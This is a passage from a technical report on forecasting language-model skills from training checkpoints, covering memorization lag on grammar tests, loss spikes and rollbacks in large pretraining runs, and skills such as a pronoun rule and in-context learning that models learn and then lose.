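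The models had 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and were trained on C4, a collection of web text, with a checkpoint saved every 100 steps up to step 2,000. The tests came from BLiMP, whose items pair a grammatical sentence with an almost identical ungrammatical one. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

For each pair, the researchers extracted the shortest phrase that contained the difference and the words needed to judge it. From "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", they took "this sketch" and "this sketches". If either phrase occurred word for word in the text from those 2,000 steps, the pair counted as exposed. The lag is the number of steps between accuracy reaching 80% on the exposed pairs and reaching 80% on the unexposed ones. The table gives the lag for three seeds of the 60-million-parameter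 model.

| Grammar rule | Example of the contrast | Exposed / unexposed items | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / sketches | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 |
| Subject and verb, verb changes | Paula references / reference | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 |
| Subject and verb, noun changes | students / student perform | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not reached |
| Irregular verb forms | the mushroom went / gone | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 |
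| Sentences with "there" | there is soon / willing to be | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 |

To check whether group size alone could explain the lag, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided each test 1,000 times into groups of the same sizes. The real lag was significantly longer than the random ones in 13 of the 14 cases in the table, all except the 100-step lag for determiners.

The researchers chose the five rules from BLiMP's 67 sets of items. They discarded sets that the models learned too early, too poorly or with too few exposed phrases, which left six. They then dropped one more because it showed no lag in any seed. The lag therefore appeared in five of six suitable sets, and there is no evidence about the other 61.

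The exposed phrases probably also contain more common words. A model learns common words sooner, so it could do better on those items without memorizing any phrase. Random groups of the same size don't rule this out, because they mix common and rare words. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed phrases whose words are equally frequent. Exposure is also defined too loosely, since a phrase that first occurred at step 1,900 counts as exposed even if the group reached 80% long before then.

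The 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on the unexposed items earlier than the 130-million-parameter model on most tests. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces small models to find general patterns sooner. But the larger model trained with half the smaller model's learning rate, which could explain the difference on its own.

### What the first grammar checkpoints would have predicted

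The study also reports how much more log-probability the model gave to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one. Between steps 100 and 200, this margin fell for four of the five rules, although a forecaster might expect a continuous score to rise smoothly before accuracy does. The next table shows two extrapolations of the margin to step 2,000, each a straight line in the logarithm of training steps. One uses the margins at steps 100 and 200, and the other uses those at steps 300 and 600. All values are in nats.

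| Grammar rule | Step 100 | Step 200 | Forecast from steps 100 and 200 | Forecast from steps 300 and 600 | Actual at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | −1.87 | −2.34 | −3.9 | 4.4 | 3.12 |
| Subject and verb, verb changes | −0.05 | −0.26 | −1.0 | 4.8 | 2.63 |
| Subject and verb, noun changes | −0.19 | −0.31 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 2.84 |
| Irregular verb forms | 0.20 | −0.45 | −2.6 | 3.4 | 2.26 |
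| Sentences with "there" | 1.20 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 4.03 |

After a tenth of the run, a forecaster would have predicted that the model would end up preferring the ungrammatical sentence for four of the five rules. After 30%, the forecasts had the right sign but were too high for those four by 1.2 to 2.2 nats. A line through two points is a crude forecast, and noise at early checkpoints may explain some of the smaller dips. For determiners, though, accuracy was 21% at step 100 and 17% at step 200, far below chance, so the model had a real preference for the wrong form. Like the Pythia models' early dip on indirect objects, this preference was not visible in the training loss, which fell from 7.59 to 6.78 nats over the same interval.

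Such a dip can happen without memorization. The study reports only one average margin per rule, so we can't tell whether the dip came from exposed or unexposed phrases.

### Whether pretraining has the original effect

In the arithmetic runs, a model scored perfectly on examples it had seen thousands of times while its accuracy on the rest was still at chance. Neither pretraining study shows this. Muckatira and colleagues call their result an analogue and distinguish their lag between checkpoints from the long gap in the classic experiments. Across seeds, the unexposed items reached 80% at a median of 600 to 1,100 steps, depending on the rule. A lag of a few hundred steps is noticeable at that stage, but far smaller than the thousandfold delay in the division run.

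The arithmetic experiments give a reason to expect short delays in pretraining. Long delays occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalize, and they disappeared with more data. Web text contains many examples of common grammar rules. Although neither study tested this, a rare skill with few examples might be closer to the small-data arithmetic case, particularly if the developer repeats those examples many times, as can happen when fine-tuning on a small dataset.

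A tester can guard against both versions by scoring familiar and new items separately. In the determiner test, 873 of the 1,000 items were exposed. A model that got 90% of those right and guessed on the other 127 would score about 85% overall, and a tester who saw only that total could not tell that the model was guessing on new phrases.

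## Loss spikes in large pretraining runs

A loss spike is a temporary jump in training loss that may last one step or several hundred. A checkpoint saved during a spike can score far below its neighbours, and a forecaster who treats that score as part of the trend may conclude that a skill has stopped improving.

The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, which publishes its language models' training logs, has counted the loss spikes in its own runs. *K2-V2* (2025) covers a 70-billion-parameter model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six later models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters.

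### What counts as a spike

Training loss always fluctuates a little because each step uses different text. To separate spikes from this noise, both reports compare the loss at each step with its recent history:

*z* = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The recent median is taken over a trailing window of 1% of the planned training steps. The median absolute deviation is the typical distance between the loss and that median, and the factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the noise is normally distributed. A step counts as a spike if *z* exceeds 5, which would happen about once in 3.5 million steps under normally distributed noise. A few extreme losses barely move a median, so a spike hardly affects the baseline it is compared with.

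*K2-Horizon* groups neighbouring steps into episodes. An episode starts when *z* exceeds 5 and ends when *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one brief spike in the 375-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 nats, which gave a *z* of about 15. One unit of *z* was therefore about 0.012 nats, so a rise of about 0.06 nats above the baseline was enough to start an episode.

### When the spikes came

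After a bad spike, developers can resume training from an earlier checkpoint and abandon the later training. The table separates episodes in the final run, which produced the finished model, from those on abandoned branches. A rollback here means going back further than the latest checkpoint, which was at most 250 steps old. The largest model was trained in two phases, each on a different mixture of text.

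| K2-Horizon model | Training steps | Episodes in the final run | Episodes on abandoned branches | Share in the first 40% of training | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
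| 375 billion, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375 billion, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

In the K2-V2 run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training, most densely in the first 20%. The 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has the architecture most similar to K2-V2's, but only 52% of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. If spikes came at a constant rate, the figure would be 40%.

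*K2-Horizon* suggests that the learning rate explains the difference. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually during training, whereas the five larger K2-Horizon models stayed at the peak rate throughout pretraining. The smallest model's learning rate also fell, averaging about a third of its peak over the last 60% of the run, and 91% of its spikes came early. The 375-billion-parameter model's loss also became more stable when its learning rate fell. In three later stages of training at a tenth of the peak rate, it had only ten episodes, all with a *z* below 6.

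Neither comparison isolates the effect of the learning rate. The smallest model also differed from the others in size and vocabulary, and the largest model's later training stages used different data and longer texts. Still, a forecaster can't assume that spikes will stop after the early part of a run.

### How little warning the gradient gives

The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Developers routinely record its overall size, called the gradient norm, and we might expect the norm to rise well before the loss does.

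In the largest K2-Horizon model, the gradient norm clearly signaled a loss spike only in the last ten steps before it began. The developers estimated the chance that a spike would begin at a given step, allowing for how recently the run had spiked or restarted. For each standard deviation by which the logarithm of the gradient norm exceeded its usual level over the previous ten steps, the odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. Readings from 11 to 100 steps earlier did not measurably improve the prediction.

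Even a strong signal of this kind would produce mostly false alarms. In phase 1 of the final run, an episode began about once every 2,500 steps. A signal of three standard deviations would raise that rate to about once every 370 steps. According to the report, the rise also comes so close to the spike that it may already be part of it.

### When the developers go back

Restarting uses extra compute, so the K2-V2 developers let training continue through narrow spikes and restarted from an earlier point only for wide ones, which had sometimes harmed performance on later tests. Their monitor detected stretches of steps in which every loss was above one threshold and at least one was above a second, higher threshold. The first condition excludes isolated bad steps, and the second excludes a loss that is slightly high but stable.

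The K2-Horizon monitor worked the same way. The largest model's loss was normally around 0.9, and the monitor restarted training if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them. One wide spike began at step 84,114. The loss climbed to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still above its baseline when the developers abandoned the branch at step 84,547. They resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch passed the same steps without a spike.

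Going back to the latest checkpoint doesn't always help. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and training resumed from step 199,500. Of the next ten attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Only a rollback to step 196,000 got the run past this point. The problem recurred later, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through.

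### Replaying the same text

A spike that returns at almost the same step suggests a problem with the training text. But if the restarted runs used the same batches in the same order, then after the deeper rollback the model trained on that text without a spike, with slightly different weights.

Google researchers had made a similar observation in 2022 while training PaLM, a large language model. When they replayed the batches of text around a spike from a different checkpoint, the spike did not recur (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, 2026). The text alone therefore could not have caused it.

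Chen and colleagues found the same in small models they had deliberately made unstable. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the models learned less well. Skipping the batches that triggered a spike and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Particular text can trigger a spike, but only if the model is already close to instability.

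### How Adam's step size can grow too large

Part of that state belongs to the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Most language-model developers use Adam or its variant AdamW. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and a second running average, *v*, of their squares:

*v* (new) = β₂ × *v* (old) + (1 − β₂) × *g*²

Here *g* is the current gradient and β₂ is a constant slightly below 1. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times the average gradient, divided by √*v*. The effective step size is therefore the learning rate divided by √*v*, which is larger for weights whose gradients have recently been small.

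The largest safe step size depends on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is roughly ½*λθ*², where *θ* is the distance from the minimum and *λ* is the curvature. Its gradient is *λθ*, so a plain gradient step of size *s* changes *θ* to (1 − *sλ*)*θ*. The distance shrinks if *sλ* is below 2 and grows if it is above 2. With a curvature of 1, a step size of 0.5 halves the distance. A step size of 1.5 overshoots the minimum but also halves the distance. A step size of 2.5 overshoots so far that the distance grows by half, and it grows by half again with each further step.

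Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed how Adam can cross this limit even when the curvature never changes:

1. Training goes well, and the gradients shrink.
2. *v* falls towards the new, smaller squared gradients. If the current gradient is negligible, √*v* shrinks by a factor of √β₂ at every step. With β₂ at 0.99, it halves in about 140 steps, which doubles the effective step size.
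3. The effective step size passes the limit. The weights overshoot further each time, and the gradient grows.
4. *v* keeps falling anyway, because the formula raises it only when *g*² is greater than *v*.
5. Once the gradient is large enough, *v* rises, the steps shrink and the loss comes down again.

The fourth stage turns a small overshoot into a spike. If the gradient is a hundredth of √*v* when the step size passes the limit, and grows by 20% per step, it takes about 25 steps to reach √*v*. By then, this direction's contribution to the loss, which depends on the square of the distance, has grown about ten-thousandfold.

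Because Adam averages gradients over several steps, its limit is higher than 2. At the usual setting, the predicted limit is 38 for a curvature of 1, and in the experiments with this simple loss, spikes began near that value at every learning rate. In one run with β₂ at 0.99, the effective step size passed the limit at step 782, but *v* did not start rising until step 845, by which time the step size had grown by roughly another 37%. With β₂ at 0.5 and less averaging of the gradients, *v* rose quickly enough that the loss only oscillated slightly.

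Bai and colleagues also tested a language model with 187 million parameters, whose loss spiked repeatedly with β₂ at 0.999 and less often at lower values. In a smaller transformer, a measure of curvature along the gradient, with Adam's rescaling applied, stayed above the limit for three steps around each of seven spikes. Computing the measure at a given step requires the next step, so it partly detects spikes rather than predicting them. It also takes a lot of compute for models much larger than 200 million parameters.

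Lowering β₂ does not remove spikes from large runs. The K2-Horizon models used a β₂ of 0.95, which lets √*v* halve in 27 steps, and still had hundreds of spikes. Bai and colleagues proved their explanation only for a loss with a single weight, and they expect changes in curvature to contribute in large models. Their mechanism is a well-supported cause of some spikes, but we don't know how many of the K2 spikes it explains.

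### Rounding errors in the output layer

Adam can also destabilize a run through rounding. A language model's output layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The differences between logits determine the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged in exact arithmetic.

The loss gradients for the output layer add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average logit weights unchanged. Adam divides each token's gradient by a different √*v*, so the updates no longer add up to zero and the average logit can drift far from zero. This matters because developers usually run the output layer in BF16, a 16-bit format that rounds large numbers coarsely. In BF16, logits of 2.0 and 2.4 remain distinct, and the second token is about 1.5 times as probable as the first. If both logits drift up by 198,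 they become 200.0 and 200.4, which both round to 200, and the tokens become equally probable.

Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered compute-optimal for that size. At a very high learning rate, models that both stored and computed the output layer in BF16 failed first, those that only computed it in BF16 failed later, and those with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable in all five seeds. Rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Three methods of controlling the logits kept this error small and prevented the failure.

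These failures are slow and permanent, unlike the brief K2 spikes. Two 404-million-parameter models with different learning rates had nearly the same loss for most of training, until one model's loss rose permanently. A curve fitted to the earlier losses would therefore have produced almost the same forecast for both. Measuring the rounding error could have given an earlier warning. Chen and colleagues caused the failures with unusually high learning rates and no weight decay, so they may be rarer in ordinary runs.

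### A forecast from a checkpoint inside a spike

The invented series from the start of the report had readings of −12, −11 and −10 nats at 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens. To see how a spike affects the forecast, we can extend the series with readings of −9 at 80 billion and −8 at 160 billion. These lie on the same line, so the forecast onset is still 25 trillion tokens, about 11 doublings after the first checkpoint.

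Suppose the last checkpoint falls inside a spike, so the answer's measured log-probability is −11 nats instead of −8. An error this large is possible, because a 15-token answer loses 3 nats if each token loses 0.2. The fitted slope falls from 1 to 0.4 nats per doubling. The forecast onset moves to about 27 doublings after the first checkpoint, or roughly a million trillion tokens, which is about 45,000 times the token count forecast before.

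A robust fit avoids this by limiting the influence of any single reading. One simple method is to take the median of the slopes between every pair of checkpoints. Five checkpoints make ten pairs, and only four include the last checkpoint. The other six pairs all have a slope of exactly 1, so the median is also 1 and the forecast stays at 11 doublings.

The same robustness is a problem when the surprising reading is real. The table compares the two methods on four versions of the series. Onsets are in doublings after the first checkpoint, and the actual onset assumes that the model keeps gaining one nat per doubling.

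| What happened | Five readings (nats) | Onset from an ordinary line | Onset from the median slope | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | −12, −11, −10, −9, −8 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Narrow spike at the last checkpoint | −12, −11, −10, −9, −11 | 27 | 11 | 11 |
| Lasting loss of 3 nats before the fourth | −12, −11, −10, −12, −11 | 107 | 86 | 14 |
| Abrupt gain at the last checkpoint | −12, −11, −10, −9, −0.7 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

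When the damage is lasting, two of the five readings are off the old trend, and both methods fail. The forecaster would do better to keep the old slope and restart the forecast from the new level. After an abrupt gain, the robust fit predicts that the skill is still seven doublings away when the model already has it. Testers should therefore never discard a surprisingly high score on a dangerous skill just because it is far from the fitted line.

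Testing a neighbouring checkpoint is a better way to find out what happened. The K2-Horizon developers saved one about every 250 steps, or 8.4 billion tokens for the largest model. Near 160 billion tokens, the invented trend would rise by only 0.07 nats between neighbouring checkpoints, so a return from −11 to about −8 would point to a narrow spike. The tester has to ask for the neighbours promptly, because developers often delete most checkpoints to save space. The K2 team usually kept one every 5,000 steps.

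Few checkpoints will land in a narrow spike by chance. Half of the episodes in phase 1 of the largest model's final run lasted four steps or fewer. If all 83 episodes had lasted four steps, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance that at least one of the 42 checkpoints kept from that phase fell inside one. Longer episodes make this more likely. A one-step spike may also come from an unusual batch of text, in which case the model is undamaged.

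A normal training loss doesn't guarantee a sound checkpoint either. During a later training stage, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, and by 15 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, even though the loss didn't spike. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint tested and exceeded their earlier levels. The drop was far larger than the ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints, and a forecaster who checked only for loss spikes would have included the low scores in the fit.

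### Lasting damage and rollbacks

It is hard to tell early on whether a spike will do lasting harm. Bai and colleagues distinguish neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic spikes, but say that telling them apart reliably is still an open problem. The width rule in *K2-V2* is a practical substitute, so the spikes most likely to harm a forecast are also most likely to trigger a rollback.

After a rollback, the saved checkpoints no longer form one continuous run. The largest K2-Horizon model passed step 84,500 at least twice, once during the wide spike and once on the branch that replaced it. These are different models with the same step number, and only the second led to the finished model. A forecaster should record which branch each checkpoint belongs to and fit the trend only to checkpoints on the current branch. The 7-billion-parameter run once went back 22,124 steps, enough to remove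 several test results from the series.

Scores from an abandoned branch can still be useful for safety. If a model showed a dangerous skill on that branch, the developer knows that the same recipe can produce the skill by that stage of training, even if the replacement branch doesn't have it yet.

A planned change in training can look like lasting damage to the model. When the largest model moved to phase 2, the developers changed the text mixture, reset the optimizer and restarted the step count. Average loss rose from 0.88 at the end of phase 1 to 1.10 at the start of phase 2, and was still 0.98 at the end of phase 2. The losses from the two phases are not comparable because the text was different. A forecaster who joined them into one curve would have concluded that the model was worse after another 8 trillion tokens.

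Rollbacks also make forecasts look more reliable in hindsight. The K2 team reconstructs each final run by joining the segments that led to the finished model. In phase 1 of the largest run, the reconstructed run contains 83 of the 267 spike episodes that occurred during training. A forecasting method that does well on its checkpoints has therefore been tested on less than a third of that phase's spikes.

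## Skills learned and then lost in the same run

A model can also lose a skill without a loss spike, a rollback or any change in its training text. A forecast may then correctly predict when the model learns the skill but be wrong about whether the finished model has it. The two best-studied examples, both from small models, are a grammatical rule and the ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

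### A pronoun rule that disappeared

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained transformers with 11.5 million parameters for 4,400 steps, or about 290 million tokens, and tested whether they matched pronouns to names. Each test item is the start of a sentence. For "Sue cried because", the model is right if it gives "she" a higher probability than "he". This is a conflict item because the correct pronoun, "she", is less common in the training text than "he". In a control item, such as "Tom cried because", the correct pronoun is also the more common one.

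In one run on web text, the model got 94% of the conflict items right by step 925. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, although it still scored 100% on the control items. Accuracy rose and collapsed in the same way in two runs with other seeds, ending at 17% in both. The mixture of training text stayed the same, so the training data still contained evidence for the rule while the models were losing it. The paper's title refers to grokking, in which a model generalizes late, because these models showed a contrasting pattern of generalizing early and then stopping.

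The perfect control score rules out a general breakdown, but it doesn't show that the model still tracked gender. A model that always answers "he" gets every control item right and every conflict item wrong.

The collapse did not show in the loss curve because the affected pronouns were too rare to change the average much. Li and Sreedhar also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple, artificial children's stories, where "she" follows a female name or similar cue about once in every 600 tokens. If a model's loss rose by 3 nats on each of those pronouns, its average loss would rise by only 0.005 nats. Changing only the seed can shift the average loss by more than that. Such examples were even rarer in the web text.

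The main test had only 12 held-out conflict items, so each one is worth about 8 percentage points of accuracy. A second test with 864 items and different sentence patterns showed the same rise and fall, which makes a fluke unlikely. The level at which accuracy would have settled is less certain. All three runs count as unstable under the study's rules, because accuracy still varied by at least 20 points over the last checkpoints.

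### What a forecast at the peak would have claimed

At step 925, a forecaster would have seen accuracy climb to 94%. Fitting a curve that levels off would have given a forecast of at least 94% for the finished model, and repeating the last value would have given 94%. Either forecast would have been about 94 points too high. Allowing for the small number of items would not have helped much, since a standard 95% interval for 11 correct out of 12 extends down only to about 65%.

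The forecaster would have been right that the model had learned the skill. In the two runs where Li and Sreedhar could time the collapse against an internal measure, it began at about steps 2,800 and 3,000, so a tester could have found the rule at several checkpoints before the collapse. Someone who tested only the finished model would have concluded that it had never learned the rule.

All nine TinyStories runs learned the rule and still had it at the end, while none of the nine web runs ended above the study's 80% threshold. High accuracy partway through did not show which runs would lose the rule, so a forecaster needed something other than the accuracy curve.

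### How often the training text supports the rule

Li and Sreedhar argue that a rule survives if the training text supports it often enough. Their models kept several rules that are well supported in web text, such as irregular past tenses and the choice between "a" and "an". The models lost the pronoun rule, and a related rule for "herself" and "himself" also ended below the survival threshold.

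TinyStories and web text differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of support. Li and Sreedhar therefore edited TinyStories and trained new models on the edited versions. In one experiment, they changed "an" to "a" before words that begin with a vowel. The original text had 485,862 correct examples and 20,731 counterexamples, a ratio of 23.4. Changing half of the correct examples leaves 242,931 correct examples and 263,662 counterexamples, a ratio of 0.92. The table gives each version's final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

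| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Correct examples per counterexample | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Accuracy fell each time Li and Sreedhar changed a larger share of the examples, while the pronoun, negation and past-tense scores stayed within 5 points of their original levels. This is strong evidence that the balance of examples affects which rules a finished model follows, but weaker evidence that a model can lose a rule during training. Li and Sreedhar describe the rule as emerging and then collapsing when they changed 67% of the examples. By their own classification, however, one of those three runs never reached 80% accuracy, and the other two were still too unstable at the end to count as having lost the rule. When they changed every example, no run learned the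 rule.

Changing the training data had a similar effect on the pronoun rule. When Li and Sreedhar changed every "she" after a girl's name in TinyStories to "he", all three runs failed to keep the rule. With nearly equal numbers of "she" and "he", no run met the criterion for having lost the rule, but only one clearly kept it.

### Why adding examples did not restore the rule

Li and Sreedhar then tried the opposite edit. They trained new models on web text with added documents in which girls' names led to "she" and boys' names to "he". The largest addition had three times the density of support for the rule found in TinyStories. No run both recovered the rule and passed the control items. One run ended at 92% on the conflict items but failed the controls, which suggests that it had simply come to favour "she".

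The timing of the added documents might have been the problem, since about a third of them arrived after the usual point of collapse. Li and Sreedhar therefore concentrated them in the first 2,400 steps of three more runs. One run reached 100% on the conflict items while receiving the extra examples, but its score fell after they stopped and ended at 66%. The other two runs ended at 17% and 36%. Adding the documents only after step 2,800 also failed.

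They conclude that a rule is easy to destroy and hard to restore, but part of that difference may come from the names used in the two edits. The destructive edit changed sentences with the same kinds of names as the test items, while the added documents used different names to prevent the model from memorizing the answers. Restoring the rule thus required the model to generalize from one set of names to another. The experiment still shows that adding evidence for a rule doesn't guarantee its return.

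### The predictions that failed

Li and Sreedhar wrote down their predictions before seeing the relevant results and, unusually, reported all of them. Of the 42 predictions, 22 came true, 12 failed, and 8 could not be scored, usually because a measurement or an edited text failed a quality check.

The most important failed predictions were about which rules survive. Li and Sreedhar predicted that, within each set of web runs, rules with more support would end with higher accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.80 with the full text but −0.50 with each of two smaller amounts of it, and each correlation was based on only three or four rules. They also predicted that the two gender rules would have the lowest support in the web text, but by the count they chose, the a/an rule had less support and survived.

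That count worked poorly on web text. It detected only single-token names and missed every girl's name in the test. The researchers later used a simpler count and found fewer than half as many examples supporting the pronoun rule as supporting its competitor. This fits their explanation, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction because they chose the simpler count after the first one failed.

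In the a/an experiment, the researchers expected the rule to survive when correct examples and counterexamples were about equally common, but none of the three runs ended above the 80% threshold. A developer could count examples and counterexamples to identify rules at risk, but can't yet calculate which of those rules a model will lose.

### Whether the margin gave an early warning

Li and Sreedhar also tracked a margin, which is the average log-probability of "she" minus that of "he" after a girl's name. A positive margin means the model favours "she". In two web runs, the margin was large enough to meet their quality check. In one, it crossed zero at step 2,800, the same step at which accuracy began to collapse. In the other, it crossed zero at step 2,900 and accuracy began to collapse at step 3,000. The crossing therefore came at most one checkpoint before the collapse, which is the precision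 of the measurement.

The two events almost have to coincide, because the model gets an item right when "she" is more probable than "he". When the average margin reaches zero, the model is usually getting about half of the items wrong. The crossing confirms that the model's preference reversed, but it gives little warning beyond what accuracy already provides.

A decline in the margin might still serve as a warning before the margin reaches zero. The table compares the highest and final margins (in nats) in six runs.

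| Training text | Highest margin | Final margin | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 20.5 | 3.8 | 100% |
| TinyStories | 22.3 | 2.4 | 100% |
| TinyStories | 13.8 | 4.8 | 100% |
| Web text | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0% |
| Web text | 1.9 | −0.3 | 17% |
| Web text | 1.1 | −0.6 | 17% |

The margin fell much further in the runs that kept the rule. An alarm set to go off whenever the margin lost half its peak value would have gone off in all six runs and been wrong in three. *Training, learning and inference* (Wang, 2026) also reports that small models with similar margins can later have different outcomes.

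The height of the peak separates these runs better than the later decline does. The margin never exceeded 2 nats in the web runs, whereas it reached at least 13.8 in the others. It also stayed below 3 nats in the TinyStories runs where Li and Sreedhar had changed every relevant "she" to "he". A low peak could therefore mean that the model has learned a skill only weakly, even when its accuracy is high. But this pattern comes from one rule and a few runs, and no run in these groups peaked between 3 and 13 nats, so we don't know where to set a warning threshold.

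An internal measurement supports the same conclusion. Li and Sreedhar tested whether a simple classifier could tell girls' names from boys' names using the model's activations just before it predicts the pronoun. In the TinyStories runs, the classifier was right about 94% of the time from step 500 onwards. In the web runs, it was right only 50–64% of the time while the rule was working, where 50% is chance. This difference was visible roughly 2,000 steps before the collapse. But they designed the measurement after seeing the main results and never tested it as a forecast.

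### In-context learning that fades

The second case involves a more general ability, in-context learning, which here means using examples in the prompt to answer a new question instead of relying on associations stored in the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using labeled images of handwritten characters.

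Each training sequence contains eight labeled images, followed by a ninth that the model has to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can find a match and copy its label. But each character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters. Both methods give the right answer on the training task.

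To tell them apart, the researchers tested the model on sequences whose characters were randomly relabeled 0 or 1. Memorized labels don't help on these sequences, and random guessing is right half the time. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, peaked and then gradually declined. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling, and the model slowly improved on a separate test of memorized labels.

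Some of the same researchers had used these settings in 2022 and stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. All the evidence at that point suggested that in-context learning would last. The 2023 runs continued for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. A trend fitted to the first 500,000 steps would have predicted further improvement or a stable plateau, and a forecast made at the peak would also have missed the decline. The decline was gradual, so regular tests would have revealed it, but the training loss did not.

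Singh and colleagues varied several features of the setup to see what affected the decline:

- **More characters.** The skill reached a higher peak and faded more slowly.
- **More images of each character.** Going from 10 to 20 images raised the peak but made the decline steeper.
- **Uneven frequencies.** Making some characters moderately more common than others, as with words in ordinary text, delayed both the peak and the decline. When the imbalance was extreme, the model never learned from context.
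- **More layers.** Depth had no consistent effect, and a model with 18 layers had a lower peak than one with 12.
- **Wider layers.** Wider models had higher peaks and slower declines.

Penalizing large weights could prevent the decline in in-context learning for as long as the researchers trained the models, but the models then memorized few or no labels. If the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded. Each experiment used only two seeds, although the researchers saw no important differences between them.

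### How one strategy helps another and then replaces it

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) investigates why in-context learning appears at all if memorizing eventually replaces it. The experiments used a transformer with only two attention layers. Each sequence had two labeled images and a third to label, drawn from 12,800 kinds of characters.

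They found that the model still needed the correct label to appear somewhere in the sequence, but no longer used the image beside it. Suppose the model learned during training that character X has label 24 and character Y has label 25. If a test sequence pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, a model that learns from context labels a new X as 25. A model using the later, hybrid strategy labels it 24, because it uses the context only to identify the available labels and its weights to choose between them.

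Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the model's answers on the swapped sequences gradually shifted from the first kind to the second. Tests using only ordinary training sequences would not have revealed this shift, since both strategies produce correct answers on those.

The two strategies use nearly the same second layer. The first-layer heads initially attend to the previous token, which lets the second-layer induction heads find a matching image and copy its label. Later, the first-layer heads attend mainly to their own position, and the same second-layer heads copy the label that the model associates with the image.

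To check this, the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the initial flat period behaved almost exactly as before. So the second layer had changed little after that period, and the first layer explained the shift between strategies.

Sharing a layer also helped in-context learning get started. A model trained on sequences that it could solve only by learning from context remained on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. The two strategies are therefore in "coopetition", a blend of cooperation and competition. Progress towards the hybrid strategy helps build the layer that in-context learning needs, but the two strategies need different first layers.

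The paper captures this in a small mathematical model. We can simplify it to two numbers, each between 0 and 1. Let *a* be how complete the part is that only in-context learning needs, and *d* the part that only the hybrid strategy needs. If the shared parts are already complete, the loss is

loss = ((1 − *a*)² + 0.1) × (1 − *d*)² + 0.1 × *a*² × *d*²

The loss is 0.1 with in-context learning alone (*a* = 1, *d* = 0) and zero with the hybrid strategy alone (*a* = 0, *d* = 1). The last term penalizes having both parts at once. In the full model, *d* is a much longer list of numbers than *a*, which makes it slower to learn, so in-context learning comes first.

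The table starts from complete in-context learning. In each round, we set *d* to the value that gives the lowest loss, then do the same for *a*. This is simpler than real training, but it shows how a skill can disappear while the loss falls.

| Round | In-context part (*a*) | Hybrid part (*d*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.046 |
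| 3 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.99 | below 0.001 |

The in-context part is gone by round 6, because each step towards the hybrid strategy makes it less useful. A forecaster who extended the decline from rounds 1 to 3 in a straight line would expect the in-context part to reach zero around round 15.

The mathematical model also suggests that in-context learning should persist if it is both faster to learn and just as accurate in the end. In the original task, the matching image is a different drawing of the same character, so the match is imperfect. When the researchers used the identical image instead, in-context learning appeared and persisted, both in the two-layer model and in a 12-layer model like those of the 2023 study. This result supports their explanation, although they tested it only on this kind of task.

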